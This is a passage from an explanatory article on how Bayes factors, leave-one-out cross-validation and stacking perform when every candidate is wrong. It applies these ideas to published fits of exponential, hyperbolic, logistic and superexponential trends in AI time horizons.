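where θ* is the parameter value that makes D smallest. D is the average amount by which the truth outscores the candidate on the log probability of an observation.

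In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the same variance, and their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. For n observations with average ȳ, the log Bayes factor for mean 3 over mean 4 is n(3.5 − ȳ). If 100 observations average exactly 3.4, the odds are 22,000 to one in favour of mean 3, even though the true mean is 3.4. About one in six samples of that size would average above 3.5 and favour mean 4 instead.

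The divergence covers only the dates in the record, so the candidate closest to the truth so far may not give the best forecast. The three invented curves in the first section stayed within a factor of two of one another over three years of data, but reached a month-long horizon almost four years apart.

### Confidence by coin toss

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show what happens when two candidates are equally far from the truth. A coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. With even prior odds and x heads in n tosses, the posterior odds for the second model are

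(0.6/0.4)^(2x − n) = 1.5^(2x − n).

With 100 tosses, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 5. A result of 55 heads, one standard deviation above the mean, gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 57 to one, for the head-biased model, and 45 heads gives the same odds for the tail-biased model. Odds at least this strong occur in 37% of samples, although the data contain no real evidence for either model over the other.

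More data make the problem worse. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk, and their typical distance from zero grows with the number of tosses.

| Tosses of a fair coin | Samples that give one wrong model over 99% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Even when one model is closer to the truth, the comparison can need a lot of data to favor it reliably. Yang and Zhu changed one model's heads probability from 0.4 to 0.42, making it closer to the fair coin's 0.5 than the other model's 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of samples. The chance of this error stayed above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611. It happened only when the models erred in opposite directions. When both were biased towards tails, the comparison favored the less wrong one, as expected.

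An accelerating curve and a levelling-off curve can easily err in opposite directions around the true path of AI progress. Yang and Zhu's theory assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, so it does not apply exactly to trends, but the log Bayes factor follows a random walk for the same reason in both settings. It is the sum of many small differences in fit, and if neither curve fits better on average, that sum is mostly noise.

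The outcome is less extreme if both models can closely match the truth. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the true mean of some measurements is zero, while one model allows only negative means and the other only positive ones. If the error variance is correct, the posterior probability of either model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample, so one sample in ten gives one of the models a probability of at least 95%. A comparison of a hyperbola with a logistic curve could behave similarly if growth were exactly exponential, since both curves can come arbitrarily close to an exponential. Plotting the two fitted curves would reveal this, because they would nearly coincide.

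### Overconfidence in published research

Yang and Zhu's motivation came from biology, where Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees so often give probabilities of 100% that many papers report only the lower ones. They simulated DNA sequences in which some sites changed faster than others, then analysed them under the false assumption that all sites changed at the same rate. The true tree was among the candidates, and the model that included it was less wrong than the others. But with 10,000 sites, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 16.6% of simulations.

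Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked at published comparisons, including one of nine versions of a widely used model of the economy in which one version had a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled blocks of the original time series to create 1,000 data sets and repeated the comparison on each. A version got more than 99% in only 35% of these data sets, and five different versions were among the winners. The economists who had published the original result then used a version with a posterior probability of 1%.

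In a second comparison, based on brain scans of 25 people, the reported probability that sound enters a speech-processing network through one particular region had been 100%. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the people, some of the data sets conclusively supported a different region, and few gave weak evidence either way.

They also derived how much the log Bayes factor varies between samples for two linear regressions. If both models assume a scatter of σ and the true scatter is σ*, the variance is

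Var(ln B₁₂) = (σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + (σ*⁴/2σ⁴) · ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

The first term grows with the gap between μ̂₁ and μ̂₂, the two models' best approximations of the truth at the observed dates. In the second term, ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. Nested models share much of their flexibility, so overconfidence is a greater danger when forecasters compare a short list of well-separated, non-nested curves, as they usually do.

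Both terms also depend strongly on the assumed scatter. If a forecaster assumes half the true scatter, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor quadruples. Chance variation that would typically have multiplied or divided the Bayes factor by 5 then multiplies or divides it by 5⁴, or 625.

### What better priors can repair

The coin models have no free parameters, so no choice of parameter priors could have prevented the spurious confidence. Better priors solve a different problem, which is that the Bayes factor depends on arbitrary units and prior widths.

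A prior on the curve's parameters cannot fix a wrong error model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated regressions in which the scatter varied between observations while the models assumed constant scatter. As the sample grew, the posterior concentrated on increasingly poor models with more and more terms. Constant scatter is a doubtful assumption for AI data too, because a time horizon near the length of the longest test tasks is harder to measure than one in the middle of the range.

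Defenders of Bayes factors can reply that these failures are "user error", as Yang and Zhu put it, because the analyst left out the true model. In the coin example, adding the fair coin as a third candidate with equal prior probability solves the problem. After 55 heads, the head-biased model then has a probability of 49% instead of 98%, and the fair coin has 50%.

The analyst can also check whether any candidate fits the data in absolute terms. With 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds favour the head-biased model over the tail-biased one by more than 400,000 to one. But the head-biased model predicts 600 heads with a standard deviation of about 15. The result is more than five standard deviations below that, so both models are clearly wrong. The check needs plenty of data, because 55 heads in 100 tosses would be only one standard deviation from the same model's prediction. Yang and Zhu add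 that biologists have spent three decades improving their models without arriving at a true one, and that a method should not be so sensitive to its models being wrong.

A forecaster of AI trends cannot add the true model to the candidates but can include models that lie between them. For example, varying the exponent k in the previous section's growth law gives models between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Yao and colleagues also prefer a larger model that contains the candidates, where feasible. The blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), which discusses the paper of the same name, notes that the boundary between a discrete list of models and a continuous family is arbitrary, since analysts can embed the list in a continuous family or cut a continuous parameter into discrete values.

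A commenter on the post recommends another remedy, Huggins and Miller's "BayesBag", which averages the posterior over many resampled versions of the data. For 55 heads in 100 tosses, this lowers the probability of the head-biased model from 98% to about 82%. That is still too high for a model no better than its rival, but it no longer looks conclusive.

### The marginal likelihood as a record of predictions

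When no candidate is true, one can still ask which of them predicts best. The marginal likelihood already measures this in one sense. By the ordinary rules of probability, it is a product of one-step-ahead predictions:

m(y | M) = p(y₁ | M) · p(y₂ | y₁, M) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, M) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M).

The model predicts the first observation from the prior alone, updates its parameters, predicts the second, and so on. Each factor is the probability density the model assigned to the actual observation.

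Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others instead, including later ones. The sum of the log densities estimates the model's ELPD, its expected score on new data from the same process:

ELPD_loo = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ, M).

The four-point example shows both calculations, using the expected-posterior priors with the imaginary observation at t* = 1. These priors gave a Bayes factor of 6.6 for steady over accelerating growth. The forecasts are one step ahead and are shown with their standard deviations. The last two columns give the density of the observed value under steady growth divided by its density under acceleration.

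| Year | Steady growth predicts | Acceleration predicts | Observed | Ratio, predicting from earlier years | Ratio, predicting from all other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 ± 1.7 | 0.0 ± 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.5 ± 1.9 | 2.9 ± 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.7 ± 1.6 | 4.5 ± 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 4.0 ± 1.5 | 6.1 ± 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Product | | | | 6.6 | 4.5 |

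The leave-one-out ratios multiply to 4.5, which is an ELPD difference of 1.5. Riha and colleagues note that a difference of 4 or less can mean that two models predict equally well, so a difference of 1.5 is no basis for choosing between these models. More than half of it comes from year four, the only year that leave-one-out predicts from earlier data alone, as a real forecast must.

The predictive reading also explains why changing the time unit from years to months raised the Bayes factor so much under equal, very wide priors. The whole increase comes from the first prediction, which the models make without data. After one observation, their predictions no longer depend on the time unit.

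*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves that if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the log marginal likelihood exactly equals a sum of cross-validation scores. The sum has one term for each number of held-out observations p, from 1 to all n. Each term is the average log score for predicting a held-out observation from the data not held out, taken over every way of holding out p observations. The first term is the leave-one-out score, and the last is the score of the prior with no training data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to include validation sets as large as the whole data set.

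Fong and Holmes agree that a model should not lose because an analyst struggled to specify its prior. They suggest using 10% or 50% of the data for training before scoring begins. In a test on 100 simulated observations from a sloping line, this method correctly chose the line under every prior they tried, whereas the full marginal likelihood was higher for a constant model when the prior on the slope was very wide. The resulting score has the same form as a type of intrinsic Bayes factor, and it also needs enough data to set some aside for training.

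### The case for Bayes factors, and the limits of leave-one-out

Fong and Holmes nevertheless give one of the strongest arguments for the marginal likelihood. They prove that, for exchangeable data, it is the only score of its kind that does not depend on the order of the data or how the analyst groups them. The proof does not require any candidate model to be true, so it also applies in the M-open setting. It shows that the score is coherent, but a coherent score can still give unreliable confidence, as it does in the coin example.

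Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result by Jun Shao that, in a linear regression problem, leave-one-out does not reliably pick the true model even when it is among the candidates and the data are unlimited. This is because leaving out a single observation penalises complexity too little. Reliable selection would require holding out nearly all the data as the sample grows. The problem matters less for AI trends, where no candidate is true, but leave-one-out may still prefer a bent curve to a straight one too readily.

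Small samples are a more serious problem. Yao and colleagues found that their leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A quadratic with an unknown error variance has four parameters, so it would need at least 20 observations, far more than the seven AI systems behind Kwa and colleagues' faster trend. Predictively consistent priors can make a flexible curve's predictions more sensible, but they do not add observations to test it on.

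### Averaging and stacking

In Bayesian model averaging, the weights are the posterior probabilities, so the candidate closest to the truth eventually dominates the forecast, even if it is wrong. Stacking instead chooses the weights whose combined forecast does best on the held-out observations. Yao and colleagues find the weights w₁, …, w_K that maximise

Σᵢ ln[ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ, Mₖ) ],

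where no weight is negative and they add up to one.

In an example with a true mean of 3.4, model averaging ends up using only the model with mean 3, while stacking keeps a combination of models and predicts better except in very small samples. Adding copies of a candidate model doesn't change the stacked forecast.

Yao and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated regressions with 15 predictors. When each candidate contained only one predictor, so that all were wrong, stacking predicted best even in small samples. When the true model was among the candidates, stacking found it in large samples, but model averaging did not. They attribute that failure to the priors on the coefficients, which were defaults. Model averaging might have done better with priors of the kind described in the last two sections.

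Stacking can also give extreme weights when there are few data. In the four-point example, the steady-growth model predicts every left-out observation better, so it gets a weight of 100%, although the ELPD difference is too small to distinguish the models. Yao and colleagues suggest putting a prior on the weights to stabilise them.

Another limit is that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce a truth that combines the candidate models in some other way. Yoo (2018) emphasises this in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge it. Suppose that automated research speeds up AI progress while a shortage of chips slows it down. The true path might then run between an accelerating curve and a flattening one, but a mixture of the two forecasts would have one peak for fast growth and another for slow growth, possibly with little probability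 in between.

### Two trends and one forecast date

An invented example shows how the two kinds of weight affect a forecast. Suppose two trends are still being considered, and each gives a normal distribution for the date when AI systems reach a month-long horizon. The date is 3.0 ± 0.5 years away under steady growth and 1.5 ± 0.3 years away under accelerating growth. Steady growth has a posterior probability of 90%, but stacking gives it a weight of 60% because the accelerating trend better predicted several of the held-out AI systems.

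| | Weight on acceleration | Chance within two years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth alone | 0% | 2% | 3.0 years |
| Model averaging | 10% | 12% | 2.9 years |
| Stacking | 40% | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Accelerating growth alone | 100% | 95% | 1.5 years |

The 12% from model averaging is the probability of reaching the horizon within two years if one of the two trends is true and the priors are reasonable. If neither trend is true, the 90% may be partly luck, as in the coin example. If chance had instead produced odds of nine to one for acceleration, the same calculation would have given 86%.

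The 40% weight from stacking is the share of the accelerating forecast in the mixture that best predicted held-out past observations, not the probability that growth is accelerating. Reading the 39% as a probability about the future assumes that this mixture will keep predicting well after the data end. It also assumes that the whole future path follows one trend or the other, which stacking did not test because it scored observations one at a time. The mixture's median of 2.5 years falls between its two peaks, at a date that is not the most likely one under either trend.

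A forecaster in this position should report the date under each trend as well as the combined figure. Readers can then apply their own weights and see that the choice between the trends matters more than the uncertainty within either one.

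## What have comparisons of AI trends found so far?

Most comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 find that AI capabilities have recently grown faster than their long-run average, at least in programming and mathematics. They do not settle whether growth will keep accelerating, stay at the faster rate or level off. Some of the disagreement between forecasters comes from comparing curves fitted in different ways. Most of the rest comes from differing opinions about what drives AI progress, which trend data can hardly test.

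### Why exponential growth fits so well

Kwa and colleagues chose exponential growth largely because it fitted the data closely. A straight line through the log horizons of 12 frontier AI systems had an R² of at least 0.96 in every version of the data and method they tried. Growth by the same number of minutes each year and hyperbolic growth both fitted poorly.

Kwa and colleagues reported no fits for more flexible curves, which they thought were more likely to overfit 12 points than to predict well. A double exponential with little curvature looks almost straight on a log scale, and the early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential. They concluded that it is essentially impossible to predict whether or when growth will level off until it starts to do so.

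A high R² is weak evidence against a bend. Nearly all of the variation in the log horizon comes from its overall rise since 2019, which a straight line captures whether or not the trend bends. Suppose the growth rate of the log horizon rises steadily to twice its initial value over the record, with evenly spaced AI systems and no noise. A straight line would still have an R² of 0.993. If the growth rate rose to five times its initial value, R² would be 0.97, which would also have met Kwa and colleagues' standard.

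OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), which hints at faster growth, but there were too few AI systems to tell whether this was noise. A formal test was left to future work.

### Errors in minutes or in logarithms

In 2025, after METR published its result for GPT-5, a blogger claimed that hyperbolic growth fitted the horizons better than exponential growth. The proposed curve was

H = C/(tₛ − t)^q,

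where the horizon H becomes infinite at date tₛ and a larger q makes the final rise steeper. The fitted singularity fell in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. With q = 2, the total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

A second blogger pointed out that the comparison was unfair. The code fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself and the exponential by minimising squared errors in the horizon's logarithm, then scored both on the horizon itself. A curve that is 20% too high misses GPT-2's horizon by 0.4 seconds and o3's by 22 minutes. These errors are equal on the log scale, but on the raw scale the squared error for o3 is about 11 million times larger, so a raw-scale fit depends almost entirely on the last few AI systems.

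When the second blogger refitted the exponential on the raw scale, its error fell to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted on the log scale. The first blogger accepted the correction and edited the post. The q = 1 forecast has since failed too. Four months after the predicted singularity, METR (2026) put the longest horizon at about 12 hours.

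The correction removed the evidence for hyperbolic growth but did not rule it out. The second blogger also tried two other curves. A double exponential, which implies much faster growth from now on, fitted about as well as the exponential. An S-shaped curve, which implies much slower growth, fitted better but had more parameters.

### Has growth already passed its inflection point?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued for a coming plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. Their curve levels off in the horizon itself, unlike the logistic curve in the first section, which levels off in the log horizon:

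h = γ · S(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best-fitting inflection point was 6 June 2025. At that point the horizon is half its ceiling, and its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half the initial rate.

They also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of a base capability and a boost from reasoning. Each factor can follow a logistic curve, an exponential or a flexible spline. With logistic curves, the base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the boost from reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

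| Curve | What they fitted it to | Mean squared error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | horizons | 27 |
| Single exponential (Kwa and colleagues' method) | log horizons | 340 |
| Two-part, logistic | results on individual tasks | 204 |
| Two-part, spline | results on individual tasks | 512 |
| Two-part, exponential | results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

This comparison has the same mismatch as the hyperbola post. The single logistic curve minimises the error in the last column, while the exponential minimises a different error. The two-part exponential becomes a single exponential when the reasoning boost is zero, so its best fit could not be worse than the single exponential's if both were fitted and scored on the same criterion. Yet its error is more than eight times as large. Similarly, the two-part logistic model includes the single logistic curve as a special case,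 but its error is over seven times as large. These scores therefore cannot be used to rank the curves.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also note that their models have more parameters than the exponential and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible. The title of the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much more confident.

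Later results went against the single logistic curve. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI released o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, seven weeks before the inflection date, so a curve passing near o3's horizon has a ceiling of roughly four hours. By March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate is very uncertain and comes from a larger set of tasks than Ge and colleagues used. But METR still got 7 hours 11 minutes after leaving out the publicly available tasks, the change that lowered the estimate most of all those it tried for this AI system.

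The long-run exponential's forecast was also wrong. If the horizon had kept doubling every 207 days after o3, it would have been about five hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The measured horizon was longer, which supports a faster recent trend.

The two-part model is harder to test, partly because its forecast stays close to the exponential's until about July 2026 and only then flattens. The roughly doubled progress at Anthropic that METR reported in November 2026 does not look like a plateau, but it concerns one company and is not a test of this curve. Ge and colleagues also say that the plateau is built into the model unless another breakthrough arrives. They prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last one. If growth continues, a supporter of the model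 can add a third curve for the new breakthrough. The forecast therefore depends on how often breakthroughs happen, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

### Four trends with the same likelihood

A blog post by Moss, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), compares the trends on more equal terms, using the same task results and the same likelihood for all of them. The likelihood comes from item response theory, which test designers use to put students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale. Moss gives each task a difficulty that depends on how long people need for it, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. AI systems' ability then follows one of four trends over time: linear, quadratic, a power law or an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

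The four trends' leave-one-out scores (ELPD) differed by at most about 6. This is above the difference of 4 that Riha and colleagues treat as possibly negligible, so the number alone does not prove a tie. When Moss added METR's older AI systems, however, the largest difference fell to about 3. The forecasts for a 50% horizon differ far more:

| Trend | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
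|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Leave-one-out scoring is a lenient test of forecasting because it measures how well a trend fills gaps in the data rather than how well it predicts results after the data end. If each held-out observation is one AI system's result on one task, as is usual with such data, the system's results on other tasks still help to locate the trend at its release date, as do the results of systems released before and after it.

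The fitted power law bends upward, and Moss reports that under this trend the data do not support growth slower than exponential. But the curve with a ceiling fits about as well and flattens before the horizon reaches a month, so that conclusion may not hold across families of curves.

Moss also tried a trend with a singularity, and the posterior for the singularity date hardly differed from the prior. This matches the four-point example, in which the likelihood levelled off once the singularity was a few years beyond the data. A posterior probability for a singularity before 2030, for example, would therefore come almost entirely from the forecaster's prior rather than from METR's data.

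The intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss warns, because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. Moss did not test how the results depend on the priors, but did not expect them to matter much with so many task results. That expectation is reasonable for task difficulty, since each task has results from many AI systems, but less convincing for the curvature of the trend, which depends on differences among a small number of systems.

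### METR's replies

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. Moss then also fitted the curves to all the data. The scores remained close, but including the older AI systems produced a visible kink that no single smooth trend followed well. Moss did not fit a line with a break, partly because the computations take a long time.

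Most of the discussion was about the 80% horizon. Moss distinguished between a typical task of a given length and a randomly chosen task of that length. Some tasks are much harder than average and lower the success rate, so the horizon is shorter for random tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the linear trend gave 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, while METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

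METR's researchers agreed that the definition based on random tasks is right, but said their published method was already closer to it. They fit their success curve to all the tasks at each length, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve less steep. Moss accepted that the post had wrongly described METR's figures as applying to typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI systems. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that Moss's measure of variation included tasks whose human completion times were only estimates, which added noise.

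Changing the definition of the horizon shifts the predicted date of a capability but gives no reason to prefer either trend. In Moss's results, using random instead of typical tasks delays a one-month 80% horizon by 11 months under the quadratic trend and by 20 months under the linear trend.

### Forecasting AI systems that came later

Epoch AI tested its eight curves on AI systems released after the ones used to fit the curves. The first fit used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon and up to June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch AI then used each curve to predict the later results, added one more observation to the fitting data, and repeated the process. The main score was the average size of the errors over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

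Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI systems did best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the log time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. On the fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best.

WeirdML V2 allows an AI system only five attempts and no external tools, so its scores may not reflect the skills that recent training has improved. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. The three also score many of the same AI systems, so they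 are not independent confirmations.

Epoch AI does not declare a single winner. It reports a set of "best-performing" curves, which it builds in three steps:

1. Find the curve with the lowest average error at six months.
2. Remove one observation at a time and recompute the errors. For daily data, remove a block of 10% of the record instead.
3. Add to the set every curve that beats the original winner in at least 5% of these trials.

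With 20 AI systems or fewer, each removal is at least 5% of the trials, so a curve joins the set if leaving out just one system would put it ahead of the original winner. This is a useful check on whether one unusual release decides the ranking. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate, and the set is not a 95% confidence set. Being in it does not give a curve any particular probability. The check also does not cover errors that affect many AI systems together, such as test tasks that happen to suit recent systems.

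Several accelerating curves also did well on the measures that showed a speed-up, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the precise growth rate. Part of the reason is the six-month test. Suppose a straight line and a quadratic agree on today's log horizon and its growth rate, and the quadratic has c = 0.3 per year squared. Their horizons differ by 8% after six months, but by a factor of 15 after three years. A single line through the whole record fails the test because it averages in the slower growth of earlier years, but a line with the new slope passes about as easily as a curve that keeps accelerating.

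The winning pair of lines also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning system, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster at the first cut-off dates could not have estimated the reasoning line or known to include it. The test shows that the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning systems describes recent progress well, but it does not measure how well the method predicts the next such change.

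None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The quadratic could not bend downward, although Ge and colleagues' theory predicts roughly that shape between the first and last inflection points. A gradual slowdown could show up only in the curves with a break or a split.

### Extrapolating from computing power

AI developers face a related problem when they decide whether to train a larger system. They fit curves called neural scaling laws, which relate prediction error to the amount of computing power, training data or other inputs. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a single formula for several inputs at once and report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas. Scaling laws don't include dates, so to turn one into a trend in the time horizon, a forecaster would also have to predict how fast the inputs will grow and how prediction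 error translates into success on long tasks.

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) put an explicit prior on the shape of scaling curves. They generate artificial curves from this prior, hide the end of each one and train a neural network to predict it. Given the start of a real curve, the trained network produces an approximate probability distribution for the rest. This method doesn't require choosing a formula or computing a marginal likelihood. Lee and colleagues report better predictions than with existing methods, particularly when there are few observations.

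The prior used by Lee and colleagues includes smooth declines in error, declines with one to three breaks, and curves where the error rises for a while before falling again. If a training curve with breaks declines throughout, the hidden part always starts after the last break, so the network never has to predict a new one. They made this choice because new breaks are too hard to foresee and allowing for them made the predictions excessively uncertain. In a forecast of AI capabilities, the same choice would rule out both a new breakthrough and a sudden slowdown.

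### Prior odds from theory

None of these comparisons reports a Bayes factor or uses expected-posterior, integral or compatible priors, and there may be no published application of those methods to AI trends yet. R², squared error and ELPD are convenient because they are less sensitive than the marginal likelihood to the width of a prior, but they do not give the probability that growth is accelerating. Forecasters who want that probability have relied heavily on theory.

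Jacob Hilton of the research organisation ARC argued that a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons should get no more than about 5% of the weight in a forecast. He expects growth to become superexponential eventually, once AI systems substantially speed up AI research. But he objects to treating the recent speed-up as the start of that process and extrapolating it.

He attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning systems. Developers used little computing power for it at first, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once this training makes up much of the total cost, it can grow only as fast as the overall budget, and progress should return towards the long-run rate. A later technique could cause another jump, but the size of the current one gives no information about how often such techniques appear.

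Hilton also has a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI system that learns from tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing power to train. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon.

A simple model he described elsewhere leads to the same relationship. An AI system draws n_M random numbers and a task draws n_T from the same distribution. The system succeeds if the largest number is one of its own, which has probability

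P(success) = n_M/(n_M + n_T) = S(ln n_M − ln n_T).

This is METR's success curve with β = 1. If n_T is proportional to the length of the task and n_M to computing power, the 50% horizon is also proportional to computing power. In METR's data, the fitted β ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 across AI systems, fairly close to the predicted value of 1. However, Hilton notes that the model ignores failures on easier parts of a task.

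He recommends forecasting by extending an exponential based on a period as long as the forecast, such as the last year of data for a one-year forecast or the last five years for a five-year one.

A member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly agreed with Hilton about the data but based the group's case for superexponential growth mainly on theory. The group's original forecast gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight, and the member was considering giving superexponential growth more. The main argument is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting errors. Going from one hour to ten requires many new skills, but someone who can make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any to continue for ten million. Each doubling of the horizon should therefore be easier than the last.

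Hilton doubts that any skill works for projects of every length, because combining the results of ten enormous projects could itself be a hard task. The available evidence does not show the predicted pattern either. Fithian found that the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is harder for AI systems than the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, which points the other way, at least for tasks of that length.

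The two positions lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a comparison gave a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of superexponential growth. Someone who gave it a 5% probability beforehand would end at 14%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 75%. The first person would need a Bayes factor of 19 to reach even odds. Hilton chose the 5% weight after seeing the data, so it is not strictly a prior, but it is close to one because both sides think the data carry little information on this point.

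The disagreement is also partly about what the probability refers to. Growth could become superexponential in 2030 for reasons unrelated to the bend of 2024 and 2025. One of the AI Futures Project's models allowed for a switch from exponential to superexponential growth at some point. A comparison should treat that model as a separate candidate from a curve that has been accelerating all along. Past data would hardly distinguish a model with a later switch from plain exponential growth, so its posterior probability would stay close to its prior.

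In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) accepts a good argument for eventual superexponential growth. It warns that the AI Futures Project's forecast is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this.

### Does an infinite horizon make sense?

The argument for a finite-time singularity starts from the point that an artificial general intelligence could have an infinite horizon, which Kwa and colleagues also make. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so reaching an infinite horizon would require a long-term trend that is faster than exponential.

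Hilton replied that this leaves out small errors. Suppose an AI system completes million-year tasks 99% of the time, and longer tasks are sequences of these tasks with independent failures. Its success rate is then 90% on a ten-million-year task and falls to 50% at about 69 million years, so its horizon is enormous but finite. The AI Futures Project member called this the main argument against a singularity, but found it implausible that an extremely capable AI system would fail almost every time on a long enough task. The member tentatively thought that horizons would become infinite on a set of tasks free of ambiguities and bugs.

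The answer also depends on the measure. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people who had attempted their tasks, the 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI systems with human success rates on these tasks instead of a fixed success rate. An AI system could then match people at every task length even though both fail more often on longer tasks. According to the post, a superexponential curve with a singularity has weak support on METR's measure and stronger support on the human-relative one. But if the measured human success rates on long tasks are too low, AI systems will seem to catch up with people too early, and the estimated date of the singularity will be too early as well.

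In a later post, Hilton described evidence from mathematics that could change his mind. He quoted Noam Brown's account, in which AI systems could at first solve problems that would take a skilled person about five seconds, then a minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes, with roughly a year between steps. If this tenfold yearly growth continued, the figure for 2026 would be about 15 hours. Brown did not expect AI systems to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven mathematics problems, before about 2028, but he said that it happened much sooner. If such a problem takes a skilled person thousands of hours, the time increased from 100 minutes by a factor of more than 1,000.

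Hilton says that strong support for this break in the trend would be substantial evidence against his argument, and would make him especially doubt his assumption that tasks which are long for people are also long for AI systems. But famous solved problems are selected because the AI succeeded, while a 50% time horizon also takes into account failures on similar problems. Hilton wants a study that accounts for this selection and for the computing power used on each attempt. A commenter's quick check of Epoch AI's mathematics scores found no clear acceleration apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that the human time horizon could still have accelerated, because a steady rise in the scores might correspond to faster-than-exponential growth in the time people would need.

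## How much can so few, noisy data points decide?

METR's time-horizon record since 2019 is long enough to show that growth has sped up, but a three-year record usually would not be. Even the longer record cannot show whether growth jumped to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating. The time-horizon estimates also share many of their errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent estimates would.

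### What a curve gains over a line

Let the log horizon be in doublings, so that a growth rate of 2 means two doublings a year. If the rate rises steadily by r over T years, the log horizon follows a quadratic with c = r/(2T). The best straight line misses this curve by an average squared gap of

c²T⁴/180 = r²T²/720.

Suppose n AI systems are spread evenly over the record, with normal scatter of standard deviation s. Each squared gap, divided by 2s², adds to the quadratic's advantage in log-likelihood. The true curvature therefore gains about

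n r² T² / (1440 s²).

The table uses a scatter of 0.6 doublings, which is a factor of 1.5 in the horizon.

| AI systems (n) | Years (T) | Rise in growth rate (r) | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 1 doubling a year | 0.26 |
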